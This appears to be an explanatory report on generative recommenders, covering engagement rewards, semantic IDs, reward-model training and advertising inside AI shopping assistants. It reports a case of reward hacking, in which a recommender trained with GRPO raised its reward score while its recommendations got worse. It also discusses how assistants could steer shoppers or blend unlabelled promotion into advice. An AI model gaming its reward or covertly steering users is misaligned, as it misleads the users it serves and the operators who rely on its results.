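# Generative recommenders and the move from ranking items to producing content

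## What is the difference between recommending an item and producing one?

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a recommender system as an algorithm that picks which items to show users from a large set, and gives the YouTube homepage as one example. For most of the field's history, film studios, shops, journalists and ordinary users made the items, and the software chose among them. Some companies now let the software make part of what it shows, such as a line of sales copy, a picture or, occasionally, a whole video.

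Much of a recommender system stays the same when it moves from ranking items to producing content, so this section explains ranking first. For example, a shopper opens a shop's app to look for running shoes.

### From catalogue to ranked list

A recommender chooses from a catalogue of existing items. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes catalogues by who fills them. In a closed system, the operator makes everything, as a newspaper does. A curated system, such as a music service, takes its items from publishers, and an open system shows whatever users post. Open catalogues grow very large. According to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, YouTube was receiving 500 hours of new video every minute in early 2020.

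Nobody can afford to examine every item closely for every visitor, so large platforms work in stages. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists four:

- Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules.
- Candidate generation makes a quick, cheap cut from the whole catalogue to a set of plausible items.
- Ranking gives each remaining item a number for this user in this context, and sorts by it.
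- Re-ranking adjusts the order for the sake of the list as a whole, for instance to break up a run of near-identical items.

For the shopper, the first stage might reduce 20,000 products to a few hundred road shoes. The ranking model scores those, and re-ranking keeps one brand from filling the screen.

The score is a prediction that a model learns to make from records of what many users did before. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write it as a function *s(u, i, c)*, the expected value of showing item *i* to user *u* in context *c*. In a classic version, the model represents each user and each item as a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. The score is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Current systems use large neural networks, but they still use the idea of matching users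 and items in a common space.

The social network X published the code of its feed in January 2026, and it has the same basic structure. According to PPC Land, the feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the ranking component, which predicts a user's reactions from past likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes.

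### How engagement becomes a reward

A platform that predicts several reactions has to decide how much weight to give each. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues that multiplies the probability of a like by one, a comment by three and a share by ten. Expected viewing time raises the score, and signs of a fake account, poor-quality news or clickbait lower it. Suppose a careful shoe review has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share. Ignoring the other terms, it scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. A quarrel about whether expensive racing shoes are cheating, with chances of 5%, 12% and 4%, scores 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.81. The platform therefore ranks the quarrel higher, even though users are four times as likely to like the review.

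Engagement is the general word for measured user activity, such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. When a company trains or tunes a system to increase some combination of these, that combination is the system's reward. YouTube, for example, changed its main target from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations in the literature, both of which can be true. One is that clicks favoured misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time served viewers better. The other is that watch time converts more directly into advertising.

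People have long disagreed about how well engagement measures what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in fast, high-volume use, reflect reactive behaviour more than considered preference. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote *How Platform Recommenders Work*, acknowledged the case for engagement in an interview with Tech Policy Press. He said that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people do spend more time on things that matter to them.

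Companies have noticed the problem too, and some now aim at longer-term measures. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, tries to get users to come back. Return visits are sparse, arrive late and are hard to trace to any one image, so the team looked for earlier behaviour that predicted them. They studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked at what preceded a change to at least three active days in each of the following two. About 4% of these users made that change. Saving images and moving from one image to related ones predicted it. Light browsing across many topics predicted a lower chance of it, once the team adjusted for how much each user had seen.

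The resulting reward adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within a session:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the value of the action at step *i*, and γ, a number no greater than 1, reduces the credit for actions further from the original recommendation. Images that users open and abandon almost at once receive a separate negative reward. The screening relies on correlations, and people who save many images may return for reasons unrelated to saving. Pinterest then ran A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to one of two versions, and found gains in engagement and retention. The company now uses such rewards in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

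Even a plain ranking system, which has no wishes, pursues a goal in the sense that training favours the orders of shoes that raise the number. That number belongs to the operator. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in its notation between the user, who judges a result by a private standard of usefulness, and the operator, who has only an estimate of that standard and also has other objectives. A ranking system can pursue such a goal without reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy from the rewards that its actions bring. De Pasquale and colleagues regard that method as still largely experimental in commercial recommenders, but Pinterest's rewards also work with ordinary supervised ranking models.

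### Three meanings of "generative"

A generative model produces a sequence, an image or a video piece by piece instead of returning a score. Recommender engineers use "generative" for at least three things, only one of which creates a new item.

To recommend an item, a generative model generates the identifier of one that already exists. It takes a shopper's past clicks and purchases as a sequence and outputs a short code that identifies, for example, a shoe in the catalogue. This code is often a semantic ID, which is computed from the item's content. The shopper sees the same product page that a ranking system might have put first.

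In the second, the model generates text about an existing item. For example, a shopper types that their knees hurt on long runs, and an assistant replies with a particular shoe and a paragraph on its cushioning. The shoe was already in the shop, but the assistant wrote the paragraph for this shopper and would write a different one about the same shoe for someone with different worries.

In the third, the model generates the item itself. For a shoe shop, that item is normally the advertisement, since the factory still has to make the shoe. The shopper might see a short video of a runner about their own age wearing the shoe on a wet street like those near their home. No one filmed the video, and it may never be shown to anyone else. On a video platform, there is no physical item to make, so the generated video can be the whole product. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has built a generator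 of this kind.

A system's name is an unreliable guide to whether it recommends items or produces them. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix recommender built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Engineers turn a member's viewing history into text and feed it to the model, and an added component scores every title in the catalogue in a single pass. To improve long-term member satisfaction and retention, the engineers give high-value viewing more weight in training. Despite its name, GenRec ranks existing titles, and members never see any text written by the model.

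A nearly identical name had meant the opposite three years earlier, when Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed GeneRec, a design that would make items, in *Generative Recommendation*. They argued that systems that only retrieve items are limited because the catalogue may not hold what a person wants, such as a given song in the style of a given singer, and because clicks are a slow and indirect way for people to express what they want. GeneRec would add a second loop beside the usual one. A module called the instructor would take in the user's requests and past behaviour and decide whether to generate anything. An "AI editor" would then adapt an existing item, for example by restyling a short video, or an "AI creator" would make a new one from scratch.

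The finished item could go into the catalogue and be ranked against human-made items. It could also go straight to the user, unranked, if the user had asked for generated content or had repeatedly rejected human-made items. At the time this was a proposal with feasibility experiments on short videos. It included checks for bias, privacy, safety, accuracy and legality, as well as a watermark to identify machine-made items.

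In the 2023 design, click-through, viewing time and retention were expected to remain usable measures of satisfaction with generated items, so the rewards used for ranking would carry over to production unchanged. The design also suggested that a platform might delete generated items after the user had viewed them, to prevent reuse in the wrong context. Deletion would protect privacy, but it would also prevent outsiders from inspecting the items.

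In *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) count any recommender as generative if it uses a generative model at some stage, even if the model only invents training data that no user sees. They distinguish recommending existing items from personalised content generation, which makes "entirely new content tailored to individual users". When the task is to recommend existing items, engineers must tie the output to the catalogue, for instance by blocking any code that matches no real product. Personalised content generation differs from ordinary image or text generation because a person's inferred preferences guide it and its purpose is to improve recommendation. Their examples include personalised news headlines, pictures of a garment on the shopper's own body, and outfits that could guide what a manufacturer makes. They add that the boundary between selecting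 and creating is "progressively blurring".

In the running shoe example, an assistant's paragraph about a shoe is new content about an existing item, so the second meaning of "generative" falls on the line between recommending and producing. The important difference for the user is how much of what they see the system can adapt to them. A ranking system can change the order of the items, an assistant can also change the argument it makes for each one, and a generator can change all of the content but not the shoe itself.

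### Steering and contesting

Steering means changing what a person chooses or wants in a direction that raises the system's reward. A system can also raise its reward by predicting a choice without changing it. If the shopper would have bought the $170 pair however the shop arranged its page, a system that put that pair first only predicted the purchase. If the shopper would otherwise have bought a $90 pair and been content, and the shop rewards the system for revenue, the system has steered them. If they also come away believing that nobody can run properly in cheap shoes, the system has changed what they want, which is usually called preference shift.

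Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, supply the formal version. They measure a firm's power by the most that any algorithmic change open to it would move people's behaviour, averaged over everyone affected. Steering is narrower, because it counts only movement that pays. Their account of how firms come to steer is useful here. Let φ be the model that was running when a platform collected its data, θ a new model, and R(φ, θ) the error that θ makes on people who have been living with φ. The error of the new model after launch is then

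$$R(\theta,\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \big[R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big]$$

Training on old records lowers the first term, which is learning. The bracket arises because people behave differently under the new model, and a firm that lowers it is steering. The same distinction holds for rewards other than accuracy. An A/B test measures the total. The company keeps the version with the better result, but the result alone does not show whether the improvement came from learning more about users or from changing them more. Steering can therefore happen without anyone at the company intending it.

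Contesting an influence means noticing it, comparing it with alternatives, refusing or redirecting it, or having others examine and challenge it. The definition includes scrutiny by others because individuals can do well even as the collective means of challenging an influence decay. Gamba and colleagues give the example of spam filtering, where inboxes became much cleaner while people's organised ability to dispute how filters work collapsed.

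Ranking systems are hard to inspect. Brookings puts Facebook's feed model at 12 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), far too many for anyone to trace why it made a given recommendation. Brookings advises outsiders to study what such systems show people instead of reading their code. Still, the shopper can sort the shoes by price, scroll to the fortieth result, or find the same pair in another shop, and a journalist can open the same product page.

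This difference raises two questions. The first is whether a system that produces content steers people more strongly than one that ranks existing content, given the same reward and similar users. The second is whether that steering is harder to contest, both for the person being steered and for outsiders. Either could be true without the other. A generated advertisement might sell no more shoes than the best stock photograph but leave no copy for a regulator to find, or it might sell far more but carry a clear label and a way to turn it off.

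## How does a model recommend by generating a sequence?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a unit from a fixed list, often a word or part of a word. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Similarly, a generative recommender reads what a person has watched, clicked or bought, in order, and predicts what comes next.

Behaviour is harder to turn into tokens than text is. A language model uses a list of roughly 100,000 tokens that is fixed after training, whereas a large platform has billions of items and adds more every minute. The history also has to include what the person did with each item, since skipping a shoe and buying it mean different things. Two designs, one from Google in 2023 and one from Meta in 2024, addressed different parts of this problem, and most later systems borrow from at least one of them.

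### Turning a history into a sequence

Conventional ranking models at large companies use thousands of hand-designed features, such as how often a user has clicked on travel videos. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced most of these features at Meta with the user's history. Their model, HSTU, takes as input a single chronological sequence in which items alternate with the user's responses. For the shopper looking for running shoes, the sequence might be: trail shoe, skipped; road shoe, clicked; running socks, bought. Facts that change slowly, such as the user's language or the creators they follow, go into the same sequence at the points where they change.

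To rank a candidate, the system places it at the end of the sequence, and the model predicts the missing response:

$$p(a_{n+1} \mid \Phi_0, a_0, \Phi_1, a_1, \ldots, \Phi_n, a_n, \Phi_{n+1})$$

Here each Φ is an item and each *a* is what the user did with it. If the last item is a cushioned road shoe, the model outputs the chances that the shopper will click on it, buy it and so on. The system scores up to tens of thousands of candidates this way and sorts them. HSTU therefore generates in a limited sense, because as a ranker it scores items that another component has supplied, much as Netflix's GenRec scores existing titles. A second version of the model helps find the candidates by predicting which item the user will respond to well.

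This design is attractive mainly because it improves with size. In their conference slides, Zhai and colleagues estimate that recommender systems produce 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens of behaviour every day, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text. Meta's older ranking models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. HSTU kept improving up to 1.5 trillion parameters, the largest size the team tried.

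HSTU still gives each item its own arbitrary identifier, and the model has to learn a separate list of numbers for each one. For ten billion items with 512 numbers each, training would need about 60 terabytes of memory for these lists alone. A new item also starts with no useful numbers because nobody has responded to it yet.

### Semantic IDs

A semantic ID avoids both problems by representing each item as a short sequence of codes from a small, shared set. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to recommendation in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, with a model called TIGER. They first passed each product's title, price, brand and category through an existing text model, which turned the description into 768 numbers. Similar descriptions produce similar numbers. A second network compressed the 768 numbers to 32, and a procedure called residual quantisation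 turned those into three codes.

Quantising a value means replacing it with the nearest entry in a short list called a codebook. The difference between the value and that entry is the residual. Residual quantisation encodes this residual with the next codebook.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses vectors of two numbers instead of 32. A cushioned road shoe has the vector (7, 4), and there are two codebooks with three entries each. Nearness is measured by squared distance, so the squared distance from (7, 4) to (6, 3) is 1² + 1² = 2.

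| Level | Vector to encode | Codebook entries | Squared distances | Code | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 4) | 1: (2, 8); 2: (6, 3); 3: (9, 9) | 41; 2; 29 | 2 | (7, 4) − (6, 3) = (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1: (−1, 0); 2: (0, −1); 3: (1, 0.5) | 5; 5; 0.25 | 3 | (1, 1) − (1, 0.5) = (0, 0.5) |

The shoe's semantic ID is (2, 3). Adding the two chosen entries gives (7, 3.5), which is close to the original. A racing shoe at (5, 3) also gets 2 as its first code, but its residual is (−1, 0), so its ID is (2, 1). The two shoes share a first code because they are broadly similar, and the second code separates them. Another road shoe at (7.2, 3.4) would also get (2, 3). TIGER resolves such collisions by adding one more number, so the two road shoes would become (2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1).

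Real codebooks are larger, and training adjusts their entries until another network can rebuild the original description from the codes with little error. TIGER used 256 entries at each of three levels. In a trial on Amazon beauty products with only four entries at the first level, one code covered mostly hair products and another mostly make-up and skin products for the face.

Because similar items share codes, what the model learns about one road shoe carries over to others, including one the shop added this morning. Rajput and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the codes mattered by assigning codes at random. On sports products, the model's top five suggestions included the product a user reviewed next 2.6% of the time with semantic IDs, but only 0.7% of the time with random codes. The best conventional model reached 2.5%, only slightly behind the new method. The gap was larger for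 beauty products, at 4.5% for the new method against 3.9%.

YouTube's version also builds viewing behaviour into the ID. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) combine several descriptions of a video's content and train the quantiser to give similar IDs to videos that people often watch together. Without the viewing data, the model found the right video among its top ten 12.6% of the time instead of 14.4%. Systems that use semantic IDs are not always generative. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed them into ordinary ranking models as a description of the item.

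### Generating an ID and finding it in the catalogue

With semantic IDs, a history becomes a string of codes. If the shopper looked at the racing shoe and then the second road shoe, the model reads 2, 1, 2, 3, leaving out the extra collision numbers. It then predicts the first code of the next item, adds that code to the string, predicts the second, and continues until the ID is complete. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, define the probability of the whole ID as the product of the probabilities of its codes. Written out, that is

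$$P(\text{ID} \mid h) = P(c_1 \mid h) \times P(c_2 \mid h, c_1) \times \cdots \times P(c_L \mid h, c_1, \ldots, c_{L-1})$$

where *h* is the history, *c*₁ is the first code, *c*₂ the second, and so on up to the last of the *L* codes. Each code's probability depends on the history and on the codes already chosen.

Taking the most likely code at each step can miss the most likely item. Suppose the model gives the three possible first codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After code 1, the second codes are almost equally likely, at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. After code 2, code 3 has a probability of 0.7. A system that always takes the most likely next code starts with 1 and ends with an ID whose probability is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. It misses the cushioned road shoe, (2, 3), whose probability is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

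Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial IDs at once. With a width of two, it keeps codes 1 and 2 after the first step, extends each with all three possible next codes, and keeps the best two of the six results. The road shoe ranks first. Beam search also returns several items, which a recommender needs. Kuaishou's OneRec uses a width of 128, and the system that Yi and colleagues built for Alibaba's wholesale site 1688 uses 240.

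Beam search can still lose good items early. In the example, it drops every item that begins with code 3 after one step, even items that might suit the shopper well. In practice, the first code determines much of the choice. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the model's uncertainty at each position as entropy, which is zero when only one code is possible. It fell from 6.00 at the first code to 3.71 at the second and 0.048 at the third, which was almost certain by then.

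Most possible IDs don't correspond to any item. OneRec has three levels of 8,192 codes, which allow about 550 billion combinations. A fourth level of the same size would raise that to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. If a platform had ten billion videos, only about one in 450,000 of those IDs would belong to a video. Engineers therefore have to restrict the output to IDs in the catalogue. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by masking, in which the software rules out, at each position, any code that is not valid after the codes chosen so far. Yi and colleagues store the catalogue's IDs as a branching tree, or trie, and let beam search follow only branches that exist.

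Even without such a constraint, models mostly stay within the catalogue because they were trained only on real IDs. In TIGER's tests, between 0.1% and 1.6% of the top ten results were invalid, although the catalogues had at most about 20,000 products and the codes allowed 4.3 billion IDs. For PLUM, the figure was under 5%. These systems treat an invalid ID as an error, but a platform that can generate content could also treat an unused ID as a request for a new video.

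### Learning by imitation

Training uses records of what people did. The model reads the first part of a person's history and learns to give a high probability to the ID of the item the person chose next. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the shopper picked the road shoe and the model had given it a probability of 0.28, the loss is 1.27. Raising the probability to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69.

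PLUM adds a training stage before this because it starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, which had not been trained on semantic IDs. The added stage used about 260 billion tokens, half from watch histories and half from text about videos, such as a title or transcript next to the matching ID. The model's top ten included the next day's video 28% of the time with this stage and 23% without it. Gemini's earlier training on ordinary text added much less, since a model that started from random parameters reached 27% with the extra stage.

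The company decides which behaviour the model imitates. YouTube gives each click a handcrafted reward and uses it to select the clicks its model trains on. Deng and colleagues trained OneRec on what they call high-quality sessions, where a session is the batch of five to ten short videos that the app returns for one request. A session can qualify if the user watched at least five of its videos, spent more than a set time on it, or liked, saved or shared a video. A model that imitates only such sessions favours engagement even before anyone adds an explicit reward.

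### Training against a reward model

A model that only imitates cannot compare the list a user saw with others it might have shown. Companies therefore add a stage in which the model generates several recommendations and learns to prefer the better ones. The platform can show only one list per request, so a reward model has to estimate from past behaviour which of 128 alternatives the user would have liked most.

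OneRec's reward model predicts four things about a session: how long the user will watch, and how likely they are to view the videos, follow a creator and like something. For a sample of requests, OneRec generates 128 sessions by beam search, and the reward model scores them all. The team then takes the session with the highest score, *S*ʷ, and the one with the lowest, *S*ˡ, and applies a method called direct preference optimisation. For a given user, the loss is

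$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{M_{t+1}(S^w)}{M_t(S^w)} - \beta \log \frac{M_{t+1}(S^l)}{M_t(S^l)}\right)$$

*M*ₜ is the model before the update and *M*ₜ₊₁ is the model after it. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the new model makes the best session more likely than the old model did, and the worst session less likely. The team applied this step to only 1% of the training data, because generating and scoring so many sessions takes a lot of computation and larger shares added little.

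The offline results need some caution, because the reward model used to select the preferred outputs for training was also used to score the finished system. Training a system on a reward model's preferences will usually raise its scores from that model, whether or not users are happier.

Other teams use reinforcement learning, most often a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model generates a group of recommendations for one user, and the reward model scores each. GRPO then measures how far each score lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

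$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If four shoes score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The last shoe gets an advantage of +1.67 and the first gets −1. Training makes shoes with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO is often unstable in recommenders, and Zheng and colleagues, from Kuaishou and the University of Science and Technology of China, traced this to how it sizes its updates. The size depends on the ratio of the current model's probability for a code to the probability when the sample was generated. GRPO caps this ratio when it encourages a recommendation but not when it discourages one, so discouraging updates can grow without limit and a few bad samples can dominate training. In other cases, the cap removes the learning signal altogether. Their alternative limits updates in both directions and shrinks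 them as the model becomes sure of the right answer. It trained more stably on public datasets, and its accuracy was competitive with other methods.

A stable method can still learn the wrong thing if the reward model is poor. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, studied this at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Their reward was the click probability predicted by one of the company's ranking models. That model had learned only from products that users had been shown, so it was less reliable for rare and new ones. When the team used it to reorder 50 candidates from the generator, it moved the product the user went on to choose up by less than half a place on average. With 128 candidates, it moved that product slightly down.

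Training on this reward alone raised the average predicted click score of the top ten products from 0.198 to 0.216 but, as expected, made other results worse. The share of cases in which the top ten included the user's real next choice fell from 11.0% to 10.4%, and invalid IDs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Mixing the reward with imitation in fixed proportions raised the click score further, to 0.239, and kept accuracy at about its original level. In a live test, however, this mixture produced no significant change in product page views (+0.09%), click-through (−0.09%) or time spent (+0.01%). The test could have missed small effects, but the higher offline scores clearly did not bring a comparable rise in engagement.

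The team's own method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only when the generator ranked the user's real choice low and the reward model ranks that choice high while placing unrelated products near the bottom. In the team's analysis, only about one case in eight met both conditions. In the rest, the model learns only by imitation. AdaGRPO ended training with 11.6% accuracy, and in its live test it raised product page views by 0.43%, click-through by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. The two live tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they do not directly show that AdaGRPO beats the fixed mixture.

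Xu and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped sharply when they enlarged the training set under standard GRPO. The model exploited flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Its score went up while the recommendations got worse, which harmed both the retailer and the shopper.

On the 1688 marketplace, Yi and colleagues instead avoided a reward score at this stage. Their method, HERO, uses distillation, in which a student model generates IDs and a teacher model supplies a probability for every possible code at each step. Ordinary distillation pushed the student towards popular products, because the teacher gave them higher probabilities and the student then generated more of them. HERO therefore trains one teacher mainly on popular products and another mainly on the rest, and uses whichever suits the product the user chose. For 58.2% of page views in offline tests,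 HERO's 240 suggestions included a product that the user clicked, compared with 57.4% for plain imitation and 56.9% for a version trained with GRPO.

### Results with live users

Several companies have published A/B tests of these systems, with baselines ranging from an entire recommender to a single source of candidates.

| System | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HSTU as ranker, Meta (Zhai and colleagues) | Meta's production ranking model | Main engagement measure +12.4%; main consumption measure +4.4% |
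| OneRec, Kuaishou (Deng and colleagues) | The existing multi-stage recommender | Total watch time +1.68%; average time per video +6.56% |
| PLUM, YouTube Shorts (He and colleagues) | The best existing candidate source, with an equally enlarged quota | Click-through +4.96%; views +0.39%; satisfaction +0.39% |
| HERO, 1688 (Yi and colleagues) | A conventional recommender | Sales value +25.3% (95% interval 21.6% to 29.0%) |
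| HERO, 1688 (Yi and colleagues) | The site's existing generative recommender | Sales value +3.4% (95% interval 0.8% to 6.1%) |

Meta's 12.4% gain is the best-known figure in the field, but it measures one kind of engagement that the company does not name, so it does not show that people spent 12.4% more time on the platform. The gain came from a ranking model that still relied on other components for its candidates. When Meta replaced its main source of candidates with the same approach, the engagement measure rose by 5.1% and the consumption measure by 1.9%.

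OneRec's abstract reports a much smaller gain, 1.6%, but this is in total watch time and over a complete system that engineers had tuned for years. Time per video rose by more than total time, so people probably watched fewer videos for longer. Most of the improvement came from imitation, since the same model had already raised watch time by 1.21% before preference training. The team acknowledges that OneRec did less well on likes and similar interactions than on watch time. A later Kuaishou model, OneRec-Think (2025), writes out reasoning in text before it recommends, and it raised time spent in the app by 0.159%.

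The two HERO figures come from one 15-day experiment in September and October 2026, with users assigned at random to three equal groups. The 25.3% comes from comparing whole systems that differ in many ways, so it cannot be credited to sequence generation alone. The 3.4% is a better estimate of what the new training method added, though the interval is wide and the true gain could be under 1%.

PLUM had smaller effects on YouTube's longer videos, raising click-through by 0.76% and satisfaction by 0.06%. But it widened the range of videos people saw. Compared with the older model, 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many Shorts made up 95% of the recommendations shown on screen.

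Like any A/B test of a recommender, these measure prediction and steering together.

### One model and one objective

These systems still choose among existing items, but they now find them with beam search instead of the older method. The larger change is in how companies train the systems.

In a conventional recommender, each stage usually has its own model with its own training target. If the first model drops an item, the last one never scores it, however high that score would have been. OneRec replaces these models with a single model that generates the whole session. It learns from successful sessions which videos go well together and in what order, which engineers used to decide with rules. The reward combines several predictions into one score for the complete list, and training uses that score to adjust every step that produced the list.

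YouTube uses PLUM only to find candidates, and separate models still rank them. Zhai and colleagues hope that training on full histories will let platforms link long-term outcomes to individual recommendations and so show less clickbait, but platforms could use the same ability to pursue any other long-term goal.

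## How does a recommender built on a language model work in conversation?

A conversational recommender learns what someone wants through dialogue, so it can ask a shopper why they want new shoes, which a model that predicts the next purchase from past clicks cannot do. The language model that runs the conversation usually relies on another system to search. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini retrieve documents, then generate an answer from them. In a shop, the retrieval system can be an ordinary ranking system or a generative recommender.

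### One exchange, step by step

The shopper whose knees hurt on long runs has told the assistant what the shoes are for and what the problem is, but not a price, surface or size. The assistant can ask a question or two before the shopper loses patience. Asking about budget will probably lead to cheaper shoes than asking whether the shopper is training for a race. Both questions are reasonable, but an operator that earns more from expensive shoes has a reason to prefer the second. Training the assistant on sales would favour whichever question tends to come before larger orders.

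The model then turns the conversation into a query, such as "cushioned road shoe, long distance", perhaps with a filter for size. This can change the shopper's meaning, as when sore knees become "maximum cushioning", a product category the shopper never mentioned. The search tool returns, say, 40 shoes with their product pages, prices and reviews. If the operator optimizes this tool for revenue, that goal shapes the list before the assistant writes about any shoe.

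Next the model chooses and explains. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, write this step as

$$M(q, I, D) \to (y, \pi)$$

where *q* is the user's query, *I* the set of candidate products, *D* the documents about them, π the model's ranking and *y* the answer it writes. If the answer names three shoes, the other 37 disappear, and the shopper has no fortieth result to scroll to. An operator can influence this choice through training or through standing instructions to the model, without touching the search tool.

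How the assistant describes each product also matters. It might say that the foam in a $170 shoe relieves tired legs and call a $90 shoe "a decent budget option". Both descriptions could be accurate and still make the cheaper pair look like a compromise. Researchers at Princeton have run experiments on book choices to measure how much a written pitch influences people.

Finally, the assistant may store what it learned. If it records that the shopper has sore knees and accepted a price of $170, it can skip the budget question next time and start with expensive shoes. Amazon says in *About Alexa for Shopping* that its assistant remembers conversations across the website, the app, Echo speakers, Fire tablets and televisions.

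### Ads beside the answer and ads inside it

On a conventional results page, an advertiser pays for a separate, labelled listing, such as a sponsored shoe, which the shopper can skip to read the ordinary results. An assistant's answer combines many documents into one piece of text, so a commercial influence on the choice or the wording may not be shown separately.

The blended answer can still serve the shopper better, though Wen, Zhang and colleagues give only two examples. On Google, labelled advertisements and premium brands dominated the results page for moisturising skincare, while the language model chose different products based on their ingredients. On Amazon, the ordinary list of gaming chairs largely reflected sales, reviews and sponsorship, while the model gave more weight to back support. The team worries that promotion can now enter without a label, through the retrieved evidence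 and the model's reasoning.

In a larger comparison, Autopilotbrand.com, a company that sells optimisation for AI assistants, recorded 12,810 recommendations that Amazon's assistant made for 1,963 queries without brand names. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*, 63.9% of the recommended products fell outside the top ten unpaid results for the same search, and 40.9% did not appear on the visible results page. Search advertising explains little of the difference. Only 14.3% of the recommended products had a sponsored listing on the page, and 83% of those also ranked without payment, which leaves about 2% that were there only as ads. The comparison cannot show whether other commercial aims, such as favouring products with higher margins, affect the recommendations.

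### What companies had deployed by late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The ads are labelled and appear below the reply for adults on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads do not influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape or rank its responses. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ad. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) calls the principle that ads do not influence answers "answer independence" and adds that the company optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

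Like the results page, this design keeps advertising from influencing the advice, but ChatGPT's replies can affect which ads appear. The advertising system uses the topic of the current conversation and, when personalisation is on, ChatGPT's replies, past chats and stored memories. It ranks the eligible ads by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. If ChatGPT suggests cushioned shoes, an ad for them is more likely to appear underneath.

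OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. A person who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. ChatGPT's own answer stays separate, but the whole conversation with the agent is advertising, and the agent can ask questions and adapt the reasons it gives, as any assistant can.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualised $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's targets as $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2030 target is a hundred times the August rate, so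 OpenAI will have to keep its promise of answer independence under considerable commercial pressure. Its help page and original announcement describe no outside check on whether it does.

Amazon includes advertising in conversations with its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the previous year. Many may not have sought it out. Shoppers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the ordinary search bar now answers some queries with AI-written comparisons or suggestions by default, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

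Amazon Ads tells advertisers in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that sponsored ads show products "within natural conversation" and that existing campaigns are automatically eligible. Gamba and colleagues list such default settings, along with fees and optimisation targets, among the places where companies set an agent's priorities. Amazon also sells sponsored prompts, which appear in search results and on product pages. A shopper who clicks one opens a conversation with the assistant about the advertised product or brand.

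The assistant can also write part of the advertisement. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice* quotes an earlier notice to advertisers saying that Rufus might generate text to accompany their ads "based on the context of the conversation". A shoe may be labelled as sponsored, but the text promoting it comes from the same assistant the shopper asked for advice. OpenAI promises that payment does not affect its answers, but the Amazon Ads guide makes no such promise.

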